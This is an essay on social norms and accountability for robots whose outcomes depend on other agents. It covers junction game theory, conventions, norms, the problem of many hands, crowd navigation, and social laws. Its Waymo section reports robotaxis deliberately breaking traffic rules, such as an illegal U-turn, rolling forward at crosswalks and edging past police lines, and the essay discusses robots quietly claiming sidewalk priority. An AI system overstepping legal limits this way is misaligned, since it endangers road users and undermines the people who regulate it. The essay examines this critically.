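# Social norms and accountability for robots whose outcomes depend on other agents' decisions

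## Background: decisions that depend on each other, norms and accountability

A robot that moves among people and other robots makes interdependent decisions, meaning that the result it gets from a choice depends on what other agents choose. Researchers draw on game theory, moral philosophy and law to study how such robots should behave towards the agents around them, and who is accountable when several agents' choices together produce a bad result.

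### Two robots at a junction

Two robots, Red and Blue, reach an unmarked junction from crossing roads at the same time. Each can go or yield. The table gives Red's payoff first and Blue's second. A payoff is a number for how good the result is for the robot's operator.

| | Blue goes | Blue yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Red goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Red yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If two robots meet at a crossing and both go, they crash and each loses 10. If only one goes, it gets 3, and the one that waits gets 1 because it can cross straight afterwards. If both yield, neither has crossed and they still have to settle who goes first. In *Coordination*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) describes two human drivers at a crossroads whose outcomes rank in the same order. The best outcome is for one to slow down while the other keeps going. Both drivers are worse off if both slow down, and worst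 off if both keep their speed.

Red's best response to a given choice by Blue is the choice that gives Red the highest payoff. If Blue yields, Red should go (3 rather than 0); if Blue goes, Red should yield (1 rather than −10). An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others'. The junction has two obvious equilibria, one in which Red goes and Blue yields and one in which Blue goes and Red yields, and the payoffs favour neither. If both robots run the same deterministic program and the junction looks the same from both roads, they will both go or both yield, and neither outcome is an equilibrium.

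They could break the tie by chance. Suppose Blue goes with probability *p*. Red's expected payoffs are then:

- from going: −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 13*p*
- from yielding: 1*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = *p*

Red has no reason to prefer one action to the other only when their expected payoffs are equal, which gives *p* = 3/14, or about 21%. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Blue, and there is a third, "mixed" equilibrium in which each robot goes with probability 3/14. This is a poor way to run a junction, because both robots go in about 4.6% of meetings (9 in 196) and both yield in about 62%. One crosses while the other waits in only the remaining third, and each robot's expected payoff is 3/14, roughly 0.21. Designers could do slightly better by making both robots go with probability 1/7, which raises the average payoff to 2/7 and cuts crashes to about 2%. But that arrangement is unstable.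 Against a robot that cautious, going every time has an expected payoff of 8/7 and yielding has one of 1/7, so either operator would gain by reprogramming its own machine.

If two robots on crossing roads both follow the rule that the one on the right goes, exactly one goes, because exactly one is on the other's right. They don't crash, and the robot that goes gets 3 while the other gets 1. A robot that comes from the right half the time averages 2, more than nine times what it gets in the mixed equilibrium. A robot whose route always brings it in from the left gets only 1, but that is still more than four times what it would get by randomising. The rule fails when four robots arrive at once, since each has another on its right.

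A traffic light helps drivers coordinate their decisions. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which agents tie their choices to something they can all observe and none of them gains by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each can expect a payoff of 2/3 if they randomise separately and 3/2 if one coin toss decides for both.

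### Conventions

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the usual philosophical account of rules like "the one on the right goes". *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a paper on how people coordinate with their own past and future selves, still treats this account as arguably the received view.

Lewis starts from coordination problems, which are interdependent decisions where the agents' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two coordination equilibria. In any equilibrium, no agent would have done better by changing its own choice alone. A coordination equilibrium also requires that no agent would have done better if any one other agent had chosen differently. Lewis further requires that at least two of these equilibria be "proper", meaning that each agent strictly prefers its own choice to the alternatives. The junction meets these conditions. When Red goes and Blue yields,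 both would have dropped to 0 if Red had yielded, and both would have dropped to −10 if Blue had gone. The robots' interests also mostly coincide, since their payoffs differ by at most 2 within any cell of the table, compared with a difference of 13 between the best cell and the worst.

This depends on the payoffs, though. If the payoff for both yielding rises from 0 to 2, "Red goes, Blue yields" is still an equilibrium, but Blue would now prefer that Red had yielded too. The game becomes one of conflict, close to what game theorists call Chicken or Hawk-Dove, and a priority rule would no longer be a convention by Lewis's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden would still count stable rules for such games as conventions.

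A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem that each party wants to follow as long as the others do. In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. His later definition adds that these conditions are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that some other regularity could have served instead. Driving on the right is the standard example, since driving on the left would work as well.

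People can follow the same convention by doing different things. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. A rule that the called person rang back, or the older of the two, would also have worked, because it would have given the two people different roles. The priority rule at the junction works the same way. People don't have to agree on such a rule in advance. A few successes, even lucky ones, set a precedent that people expect to be followed again, and acting on that expectation confirms it.

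Lewis points out that how firm the expectation must be depends on the payoffs. At the junction, it differs a good deal between the two roles. The robot on the right does better by going only if the chance that the other will yield is above 11/14, or about 79%. The robot on the left does better by yielding as long as the chance that the other will go is above 3/14, or about 21%. A little doubt about whether the other side knows the rule is therefore enough to stop the robot with priority, while the other robot keeps waiting. Designers who control every robot at the junction can remove the doubt by building the rule into all of them, but they cannot build it into the human drivers. A rule built into every robot in this way is a social law, which is fixed in advance and limits what every robot in the system may do.

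### Norms, laws and moral principles

Conventions are comparatively easy to keep because nobody gains by breaking them. Much of what people expect of one another on the road is harder to keep. For example, a driver in a slow queue saves a few seconds by closing the gap to the car in front so that nobody can merge. This is true whatever the other drivers do, but if they all do it, everyone is slower. The situation has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no coordination equilibrium.

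Social norms deal with cases like this in the theory of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. A social norm is a behavioural rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. Bicchieri's definition sets conditions on individuals. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to conform to it provided that two expectations hold:

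- an empirical expectation, that enough other people do conform
- a normative expectation, that enough other people think one ought to conform, and for some individuals also that those people may impose a sanction (a cost or an expression of disapproval) on anyone who does not

Bicchieri uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how the expectations affect people's choices. Two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Someone who cares only about these payoffs will never cooperate. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and believes that others follow it and expect it to be followed, ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second and exploiting the other person third. For two such people, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. Neither can be sure that the other follows the norm, so each has to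 estimate the chance and revise the estimate after a bad experience. Bicchieri thinks this fits the experimental finding that cooperation in repeated games starts high and falls quickly once some players defect.

A norm can therefore exist without anyone being seen to follow it. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Their behaviour makes sense only if they had a norm of returning favours, yet an observer would hardly ever have seen a favour returned. Prohibitions are hard to observe for a similar reason, since the forbidden act is usually absent. This makes it difficult to infer norms from recorded behaviour, including for use in robots.

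Laws are codified, and officials enforce them with formal penalties, whereas the penalties for breaking a social norm range from gossip to ostracism. Moral principles differ from social norms in requiring a commitment that does not depend on what others do. A person who refuses to kill will still refuse after learning that others kill, but a person who leaves gaps in traffic may well stop after learning that nobody else does. Bicchieri admits that the line can blur, since even the commitment not to kill has given way in places where murder is routine. One act can also fall under several of these categories. In the United States, driving on the right is a convention and a legal duty, and it is also a moral matter because doing otherwise would endanger people. Lewis argues that the highway patrol makes little difference to the convention, because a sensible driver would drive on the left if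 everyone else did.

Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis's conventions carry any "ought". Lewis thought they tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, and will be reproached. Margaret Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency, and that people could keep up a Lewis convention without ever thinking that anyone ought to. A robot that breaks the priority rule makes a harmful mistake, and if the rule is a norm as well as a convention, people will also think that the robot, or somebody behind it, has wronged them.

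### After a crash

Suppose both robots use the priority rule and crash anyway. Blue came from the right and went ahead. Red came from the left and should have yielded, but mud on its camera hid Blue. A technician at the company that operates Red had noticed the mud that morning and sent the robot out without taking two minutes to clean the camera.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action contributed to the outcome, whether or not the agent was at fault. Red's move, Blue's move and the technician's omission all contributed. Blameworthiness is the degree to which an agent deserves blame, given what it could have done, what it knew and how burdensome the alternative would have been. Here most of the blame falls on the technician, who knew about the mud and could easily have removed it. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another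 and may face consequences. If the city licensed Red's operator, the company must explain its conduct to the city, even if it blames the technician. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm, usually by paying compensation. If local law places that duty on the registered owner, a leasing firm that had no involvement in what happened at the junction may have to pay. People often confuse these concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against reducing responsibility to the question of who must pay.

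Not all writers on robots draw these distinctions in the same way. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, analyse a nearly identical junction, where two vehicles can each go forward or stop. They call an agent responsible for a crash if it could have prevented it, so both vehicles are responsible, since either could have stopped. Blame also requires knowledge, so a vehicle that misjudges the other's speed may escape blame because it may not know that going forward means a crash. In their example, however, both vehicles are blameworthy, because stopping would have avoided the crash in every situation that each vehicle could not tell apart from the real one.

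That verdict seems too harsh on the vehicle with priority. A robot can always stop, and stopping always prevents a crash, but if both robots stop whenever they are unsure, they are back at the cell worth 0. A fair judgment has to account for the loss from stopping and for what Blue could reasonably expect of Red, and the priority rule makes that expectation reasonable. So the norms in force help settle who is to blame.

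"Accountability" is the least settled of the four terms. A review cited by Cranefield and Oren (2026) in *Designing for Accountable Agents* counted 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider an agent accountable when it fails at a task that someone assigned to it and that it was able to do. Cranefield and Oren focus on the relation between two parties. In the account they adopt, one party first supplies information about its conduct. The other questions it and then reaches a judgment, which may bring a sanction, compensation, a correction of the failure or a change to prevent a repeat.

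These writers use "blameworthiness" and "accountability" only for events that have already happened. "Responsibility" is broader. Before an event, it means duties, such as the technician's duty to clean the camera or Red's task of yielding to the right. Afterwards, it means blame and repair, which may fall on different agents from those who had the duties. Yazdanpanah and colleagues note that the two vehicles can guarantee beforehand that both will cross safely only if they act together, since neither controls the other. Once they have crashed, however, each could have prevented the crash alone. A duty to bring about safe passage therefore falls on the pair, but whether the crash was avoidable is judged for each vehicle separately.

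### The problem of many hands

The muddy camera is an easy case because one person plainly did something wrong. If a manager also left no time for cleaning, engineers let Red drive with a blocked camera, a supplier knew that the lens collected dirt and the city never marked the junction, it is harder to blame any one of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that the two usual remedies, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

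The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. According to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), she listed it first among four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it.

Thompson's own answer is to keep looking for responsible individuals, but to ask better questions about them. *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) holds people responsible if they helped cause the outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Responsibility can be a matter of degree, but that degree doesn't settle anyone's share of the compensation. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) adds that whether an individual is responsible depends largely on how the outcome is described. There may be no one person who caused "the environmental harm from a massive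 oil spill", but somebody did skip the usual precautions at the well. Likewise, there may be no one person who caused "the crash", even though an identifiable person left the camera dirty.

Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed what all the individuals together could fairly be blamed for. Blaming only the organisation does not help, because it treats all the members as equally guilty or excuses them all, and they suffer many of the consequences either way. Thompson would therefore appoint particular people to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that after the next failure it is clear who had that duty. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson argues that this weakened its proposals for reform, because nobody can redesign a post without knowing what the person in it did or failed to do.

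This remedy requires an organisation that can make the appointment. Government officials have one, but the parties to a crash at a junction may be two rival companies, a pedestrian and a driver, with no common superior or shared records. Machines also made some of the choices that led to the crash.

Robots whose outcomes depend on other agents' decisions raise two questions: which social norms they should follow, and how to assign accountability for outcomes that several agents produced together. Some researchers would have robots learn the norms that people actually follow, others would write explicit rules for them, and others would let norms form through repeated interaction and sanctions. On accountability, some would keep it with the people and companies behind the robots. Some philosophers object that for certain harms, no individual meets the conditions for responsibility. Computer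 scientists have proposed ways to calculate each agent's share of responsibility, and some would also require the robots themselves to give an account of what they did.

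## Following the norms people actually follow

One option is for robots to follow the norms of the people around them. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, give the usual reason, which is that robots must follow human norms to be useful and accepted. A better reason is that people get through junctions, doorways and supermarket aisles by using shared norms to predict one another. When a robot departs from those norms, the people around it act on wrong expectations and make mistakes.

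The damage can spread to encounters between human drivers, as the junction with the priority rule shows. With the payoffs there, a driver coming from the right should go only if the chance that the other car will yield is above 11/14. Suppose that human drivers coming from the left always yield, robots coming from the left yield half the time, and nobody can tell the two apart from a distance. If robots make up a share *q* of the traffic, the chance of meeting a car that yields is 1 − *q*/2, which falls below 11/14 once *q* passes 3/7, or about 43%. Above that share, the driver with priority does better to wait every time, even when the other car has a human driver who would have yielded.

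Too much politeness also misleads people. If a robot with priority waits, the human on its left, who expects it to go, waits as well. After a few such meetings the human learns to go first whenever the other car is a robot, and may then pull out at the same time as a robot that does use its priority. Drivers who can recognise robots could keep a second set of expectations for them, but they would have to keep switching between the two. They also can't clear up a misunderstanding with a robot by a wave or a look, as they would with a human driver.

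### What a robot would have to know

Norm competence is the ability to represent, activate, learn, act on and communicate norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* derives its requirements from how norms work in people. It defines a norm, much as Bicchieri does, as something people both do and demand of one another. Queueing for coffee is therefore a norm, but adding milk is only a common preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it.

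The paper proposes to represent a norm as a relation 𝔻(*A*, *C*) between an action *A* and a context *C*. Its value runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), because demands vary in strength. People forbid some actions and only frown on others. The robot also needs an estimate of prevalence, meaning how many people actually comply, which can differ from the strength of the demand. Drivers expect one another to signal before changing lanes, for example, but often don't do it themselves.

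Norms depend heavily on context. When researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. A robot could identify what kind of place it is in and then retrieve the norms for that place. Or it could react to single features, such as a person giving a speech, and rely on the right features occurring together.

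To act on norms, the robot turns prescriptions into goals and drops any goal whose pursuit would involve something prohibited. Checking every possible step against every prohibition would take far too much computation, so the paper proposes that the robot work mainly from the short list of prescriptions for its context and ask when a goal is not on the list. When norms conflict, one algorithm the paper describes gives a violation a larger penalty the stronger the norm is and the longer the violation lasts. Suppose a delivery truck blocks a car's lane beside a double yellow line. If the penalty for crossing the line is 4 points a second and crossing takes 5 seconds, the total is 20. If waiting behind the truck would obstruct traffic for ten minutes at only 0.1 points a second, the total is 60, so the car should cross.

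The hardest part of following norms is learning them. People learn norms from instruction, other people's behaviour, the consequences of their own actions, and approval and disapproval, but each source has gaps. Prohibitions are hard to observe, and praise for ordinary good behaviour is rare. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, and an observer has to work out that only the queueing is a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everyone would rather be served immediately.

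Inverse and ordinary reinforcement learning both have trouble with social norms. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour, cannot by itself separate acts that benefit the person acting from acts that benefit the community. It may also miss that norms differ by role, so a robot watching a classroom could conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a robot would have to violate prohibitions to learn them.

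Neither method produces anything the robot could communicate. The robot learns which action is best in a situation but not whether the reason is a norm, a habit or the shape of the human body, so it can't explain its actions or notice that two norms conflict. The paper therefore recommends a hybrid in which designers would supply a starting set of explicit norms and the robot would revise them by observing people, taking instruction and asking for advice.

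Recent results support the worry about learning norms. *NormGym* (2026) places AI agents among others who already follow a norm that the newcomer doesn't know. Current models find the tasks fairly easy but often fail to infer the norm. When told the norm, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both completed the task and followed the norm 90.7% of the time. Another test used eight norms that the model had handled perfectly, but gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. These are software agents in a simulation, but the results fit the hybrid approach, since a machine may follow a stated norm well and still be poor at discovering one.

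### The freezing robot problem

A robot also needs to predict how people will respond to it. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed why in their 2010 paper on the freezing robot problem, *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot in a crowd freezes when it calculates that every way forward is unsafe, although a person in the same spot would walk on.

The usual planner predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids all the predictions. Suppose the robot's uncertainty about a walker's sideways position grows by 0.3 metres a second in each direction. After four seconds, the walker might be anywhere in a strip 2.4 metres wide. The strips for two people walking side by side then fill a four-metre corridor, and the robot finds no safe path. Better predictions alone don't solve this, because the gaps in a dense crowd really are too narrow. People get through because others make room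 for them, and a planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves this out.

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict everyone's movements jointly, with the robot as one of the walkers. Their method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies these by an interaction factor, which is close to zero for any combination of paths in which two bodies come too near each other and close to one otherwise:

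*p*(all paths together) ∝ (product of the separate predictions) × (interaction factor)

The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it.

In a simplified case, a pedestrian is walking towards the robot. Considered separately from the robot, the pedestrian has an 80% chance of keeping straight on and a 20% chance of moving aside, so going forward seems to carry an 80% risk of collision. If the interaction factor is 0.01 when both keep straight on and 1 when the pedestrian moves aside, the weights become 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The estimated risk of going forward is then 0.008/0.208, or about 4%.

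*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) presents a more efficient version of this approach. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) instead used reinforcement learning to train a robot to move in a way that allows for coordination with people. They report that it did better than earlier methods in simulation and in real surroundings.

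The accuracy of the 4% figure depends on the 0.01 used to calculate it, which reflects the assumption that people will make room for a robot as they do for one another. The robot will freeze if this assumption underestimates how much people cooperate, or push into people and rely on them to jump aside if it overestimates it. Experiments are needed to test whether people do cooperate with machines in this way.

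### Principles for moving among people

Trautman is also one of the many authors of a broader attempt to define good behaviour in a crowd. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the agents around it gets no worse, or even improves. The agents include other robots. They propose eight principles:

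- Safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings.
- Comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress, for instance by coming within a person's "personal" distance of 1.2 metres without need.
- Legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot is trying to do.
- Politeness: be considerate, both in movement (not cutting people off) and in signals ("excuse me").
- Social competency: comply with the social, political and legal norms for sharing space.
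- Understanding other agents: predict what they will do and accommodate it.
- Proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or resolve a deadlock.
- Contextual appropriateness: behave properly for the situation.

The first seven can serve as objectives alongside the robot's main task, with the context setting how much weight each one gets. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor should give politeness less weight than one delivering linen.

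Conformity to norms is only one of eight principles, and Francis and colleagues value it mainly for coordination. A robot that identifies the local norm for which side to pass on avoids conflicts in the corridor. Another principle, proactivity, covers cases that the norm doesn't settle. If several cautious drivers reach a four-way junction together, they can all wait a long time unless one goes first or waves the others through. Francis and colleagues add that assertive driving may even be desirable in a self-driving car where local drivers expect it.

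The principles are useful for checking that an evaluation has left nothing out, but they don't settle the hard cases because they don't specify how much weight each principle should get. A designer can cite proactivity to justify letting a robot edge into a crowd, or comfort to justify making it wait.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has tried this on public roads. Its cars used to be known for extreme caution. In June 2025 the local news site SFist, drawing on the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian was fully clear of the road, which most drivers do although it is technically illegal. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, gave a defense that closely follows the argument from prediction, saying that an assertive driver is "more predictable" and does what other people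 on the road expect. He also said that the change had made the cars safer.

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports more examples. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign that forbade it. They pulled it over but could only talk to a remote operator, because the law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. One resident relayed a friend's account of a Waymo making a rolling stop at an intersection. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

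Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product director, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Ludwick's example was the truck beside the double yellow line. Drivers must not cross the line, but they must not obstruct traffic either, and a human would go around the truck.

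That example is much easier to defend than the U-turn. At the truck, two rules conflict and the car breaks the less important one, but no second rule required the U-turn. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents, so it is unclear whether the U-turn was a mistake or a result of the new policy.

Waymo publishes running totals that compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table also gives two other measures, along with the totals for June 2025, from the trade site EVMagz, and for March 2026, from Waymo (2026).

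| Total up to | Miles (millions) | Serious-injury or fatal crashes | Crashes with an airbag deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 | 91% fewer | 79% fewer |
| March 2026 | over 220 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

These totals pool every software version, so they don't test the change directly, but a large rise in crashes would have made the overall reduction smaller. About 65% of the miles date from after June 2025, when the new style was already on the road. If the reduction in airbag crashes was 79% over the first 35% of the miles and 82% over all of them, it must have been roughly 84% over the later miles, assuming the human benchmark stayed the same.

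It is unclear whether assertiveness made the cars safer, as Margines said, because Waymo made many other software changes and added cities over the same period. Crash rates from before the change don't settle the question either. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. The current total is 0.67 against 3.77, a reduction of 82%, but the mix of cities and the method of comparison differ.

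The figures are also least informative about the errors that a robot causes other people to make. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. If a driver swerves to avoid an assertive Waymo and hits somebody else, the crash doesn't count. The figures also leave out near misses and cases where pedestrians feel hurried across the road.

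For Waymo's cars, injury crashes at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%, the smallest reduction of any type. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes the cars still have. Some may happen because a following driver expected the robot to keep moving, but the published counts don't show which vehicle was behind, or whether their share has fallen since the cars became more assertive.

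Other events suggest that the cars have picked up some human habits without much of the understanding behind them. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos in San Francisco stuck behind a van at a double solid line, a year after Ludwick said that the cars could go round. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway while others cleared debris. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until the officers closed the gap. Five days later the state barred Waymo from its freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) gives repeated entry into construction zones as the main reason, and quotes the company's reply that there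 were no injuries or collisions. Nobody has tied these events to the assertive-driving change, and the published safety figures cover only surface streets.

Hogan concludes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but still slowed down on first seeing a police car weave across the lanes. When signals fail, drivers improvise an order by nodding and waving. Waymo's cars handled this situation badly in December 2025, when a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and caused a city-scale case of the freezing robot problem. The cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but also requested confirmation from remote staff. Moe and Andrews report in *Make Room for Robots* that these requests overwhelmed the staff. There were nearly 1,600 stoppages,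 and people had to go out and retrieve 64 of the cars.

### Which habits to copy

Philosophers who study mixed traffic attribute the problem to a difference in driving styles. Automated cars optimise for safety and efficiency and follow the rules strictly, while people drive just well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules on the way. Waymo's change has made this difference smaller, but the three remedies these philosophers distinguish still cover the options.

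The first remedy is to make robots drive more like people. The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton have argued for this, saying that human drivers don't treat traffic rules as absolute and won't accept cars that do. The second is to give up on full automation everywhere and leave some situations to a human. This is fair only if an ordinary person can do what is required of them. Nobody can take control half a second before a crash, but a person could probably decide whether to pass a parked truck. Waymo's remote staff are a version of this remedy, and the power cut showed its limit, since one person can help only so many cars at once.

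The third remedy is to make people drive more like robots. Speed limiters would bring human drivers' speeds closer to those of law-abiding robots. Alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car, would make human driving more consistent. People may object that such devices take away their freedom, but nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. Some legal theorists also connect human dignity with being able to apply the law to oneself, but drivers would still have plenty of other traffic rules to apply.

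The third remedy is based on an objection to the first. Speeding is common, but it exposes others to more risk than the public has agreed to accept through its laws. A robot that speeds to fit in makes this bad practice more widespread. When human and robotic driving differ, both should therefore move towards whichever is morally and legally better, which will often be the robot's.

This objection seems right about speeding, but it is less decisive than it looks. A car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it may be blameless and still create danger, because other drivers will tailgate and overtake it. Limiters in every car would solve this, but until a country fits them, the designer has to program a car for the traffic that exists. The objection also counts against all illegal habits, and some, such as passing the stopped truck, do more good than harm. To distinguish passing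 the truck from speeding, a designer has to look at who bears the risk and whether other road users expect the manoeuvre.

### Troubles with norms

Critics in robot ethics question whether social norms are a good guide for robots at all. They list seven problems: norms can be biased towards one group; experts who choose norms for others may be paternalistic; a majority may impose its norms on a minority; people may follow norms that most of them privately dislike; people may keep bad norms because change takes effort; norms go out of date; and robots may change the norms. Four of these problems matter most for robots that share space with people.

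In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately dislike a norm but follow it because each believes the others approve of it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among American students, many of whom were uneasy about heavy drinking and thought they were alone in this. The same thing could happen on a residential street where most drivers would like to go slower but think the driver behind wants them to hurry. A robot car that learns from this traffic will hurry too, adding false evidence that the norm is popular, and a fleet of a thousand cars will add much more.

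Researchers can detect this by asking people separately what they think and what they believe others think, the distinction Bicchieri's account of norms relies on. A fleet could also help break the norm, because if a thousand of its cars slow down at once, each driver who wanted to slow down has an excuse to do so.

A majority's norms can also work badly for a minority. A delivery robot that learns how much room to leave by watching pedestrians will mostly learn from people who can step off a kerb. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition against sidewalk robots by April 2026. Moe and Andrews report that over a quarter also submitted incident reports, which included robots blocking wheelchairs and strollers. The remedy is to set some requirements in advance, whatever most people do. American disability law already requires accessible sidewalks, and a city can make compliance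 a condition of the robot's permit.

Norms also change, sometimes within weeks. In January 2020 it was polite for a reception robot to offer visitors its hand, but by April it was a health risk. A robot that updates itself has to decide whether the first people to drop a norm are breaking it or leading a change, and their behaviour looks the same in either case. Updating too slowly helps to preserve the old norm, while updating too fast makes the robot rude. A company can change a whole fleet overnight, faster than people change their habits, but somebody there has to notice that the norm has changed. For a robot that can hurt people, slow updating seems the better default, with people making exceptions when the old norm becomes dangerous.

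The hardest problem is that robots change the norms they are supposed to learn. A pedestrian in Chicago who saw a delivery robot approaching with its headlights on said, "we instinctively got out of its way". A robot that learned from such encounters would expect people to make room for it and plan accordingly, which would give people even more reason to step aside. After a few rounds, robots would have priority on the sidewalk without anyone having decided that they should, and the data would show that they were following a norm. Joint prediction is especially prone to this feedback loop because it relies on people's willingness to give way. Draft international standards would break the loop by requiring sidewalk robots to give way to people, regardless of how readily people step aside.

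The critics don't want researchers to give up on norm-following robots, and a robot that ignored norms would not avoid these problems. It would still affect what people expect, and it would surprise them more often. The problems are also much less serious for pure conventions. A robot that keeps to the right in a corridor where everyone else does treats nobody unjustly, and one that refused to would only bump into people. The problems become serious when a norm imposes burdens or risks on someone who has not agreed to them, as speeding does. Designers therefore can't choose norms only from data on what people do. Waymo says it copied the human habit of going around a stopped truck but not the rolling stop, although people do both.

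## Following explicit rules written for robots

Designers can set the rules before any robot goes into service, instead of having robots copy human driving. An inspector can then check a robot's conduct against a written rule, and after a crash anyone with the records can see who broke a rule. A written rule also stays the same however people react to it.

### Traffic laws on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed this idea for mobile robots. They had in mind a planned Stanford building with about 100 robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan all the robots' movements, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else. A social law such as "keep to the right" prevents most of these encounters. Each programmer gives up some options and in return can rely on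 what the other robots will do.

Their test case is a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. If the robots can't sense one another, a law can still prevent collisions by making them all follow one fixed tour of the grid without stopping, though this is very slow. On a 100-by-100 grid, the tour takes 10,000 steps, so a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

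If robots can detect others in adjacent cells, the law can leave them more freedom. Giving way to the right leads to deadlocks, such as when four robots meet at a junction. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead lay a network of one-way streets over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. Because every street is one-way, no more than two robots can reach a junction at once, so the rule always picks one. More complicated rules govern the blocks between the streets. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that, if there are few robots for the size of the grid, no collisions occur and a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. A trip of *n* steps may therefore take up to about three times as long, but each robot still plans its own route.

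In their general definition, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, φ), each of which prohibits action *a* whenever condition φ holds. The designers list the "focal" states that an agent might start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents legally do. A law can fail because it is too lax, so that other agents get in the way, or because it is too strict, like a ban on all movement, which would prevent collisions but also keep robots from reaching their destinations.

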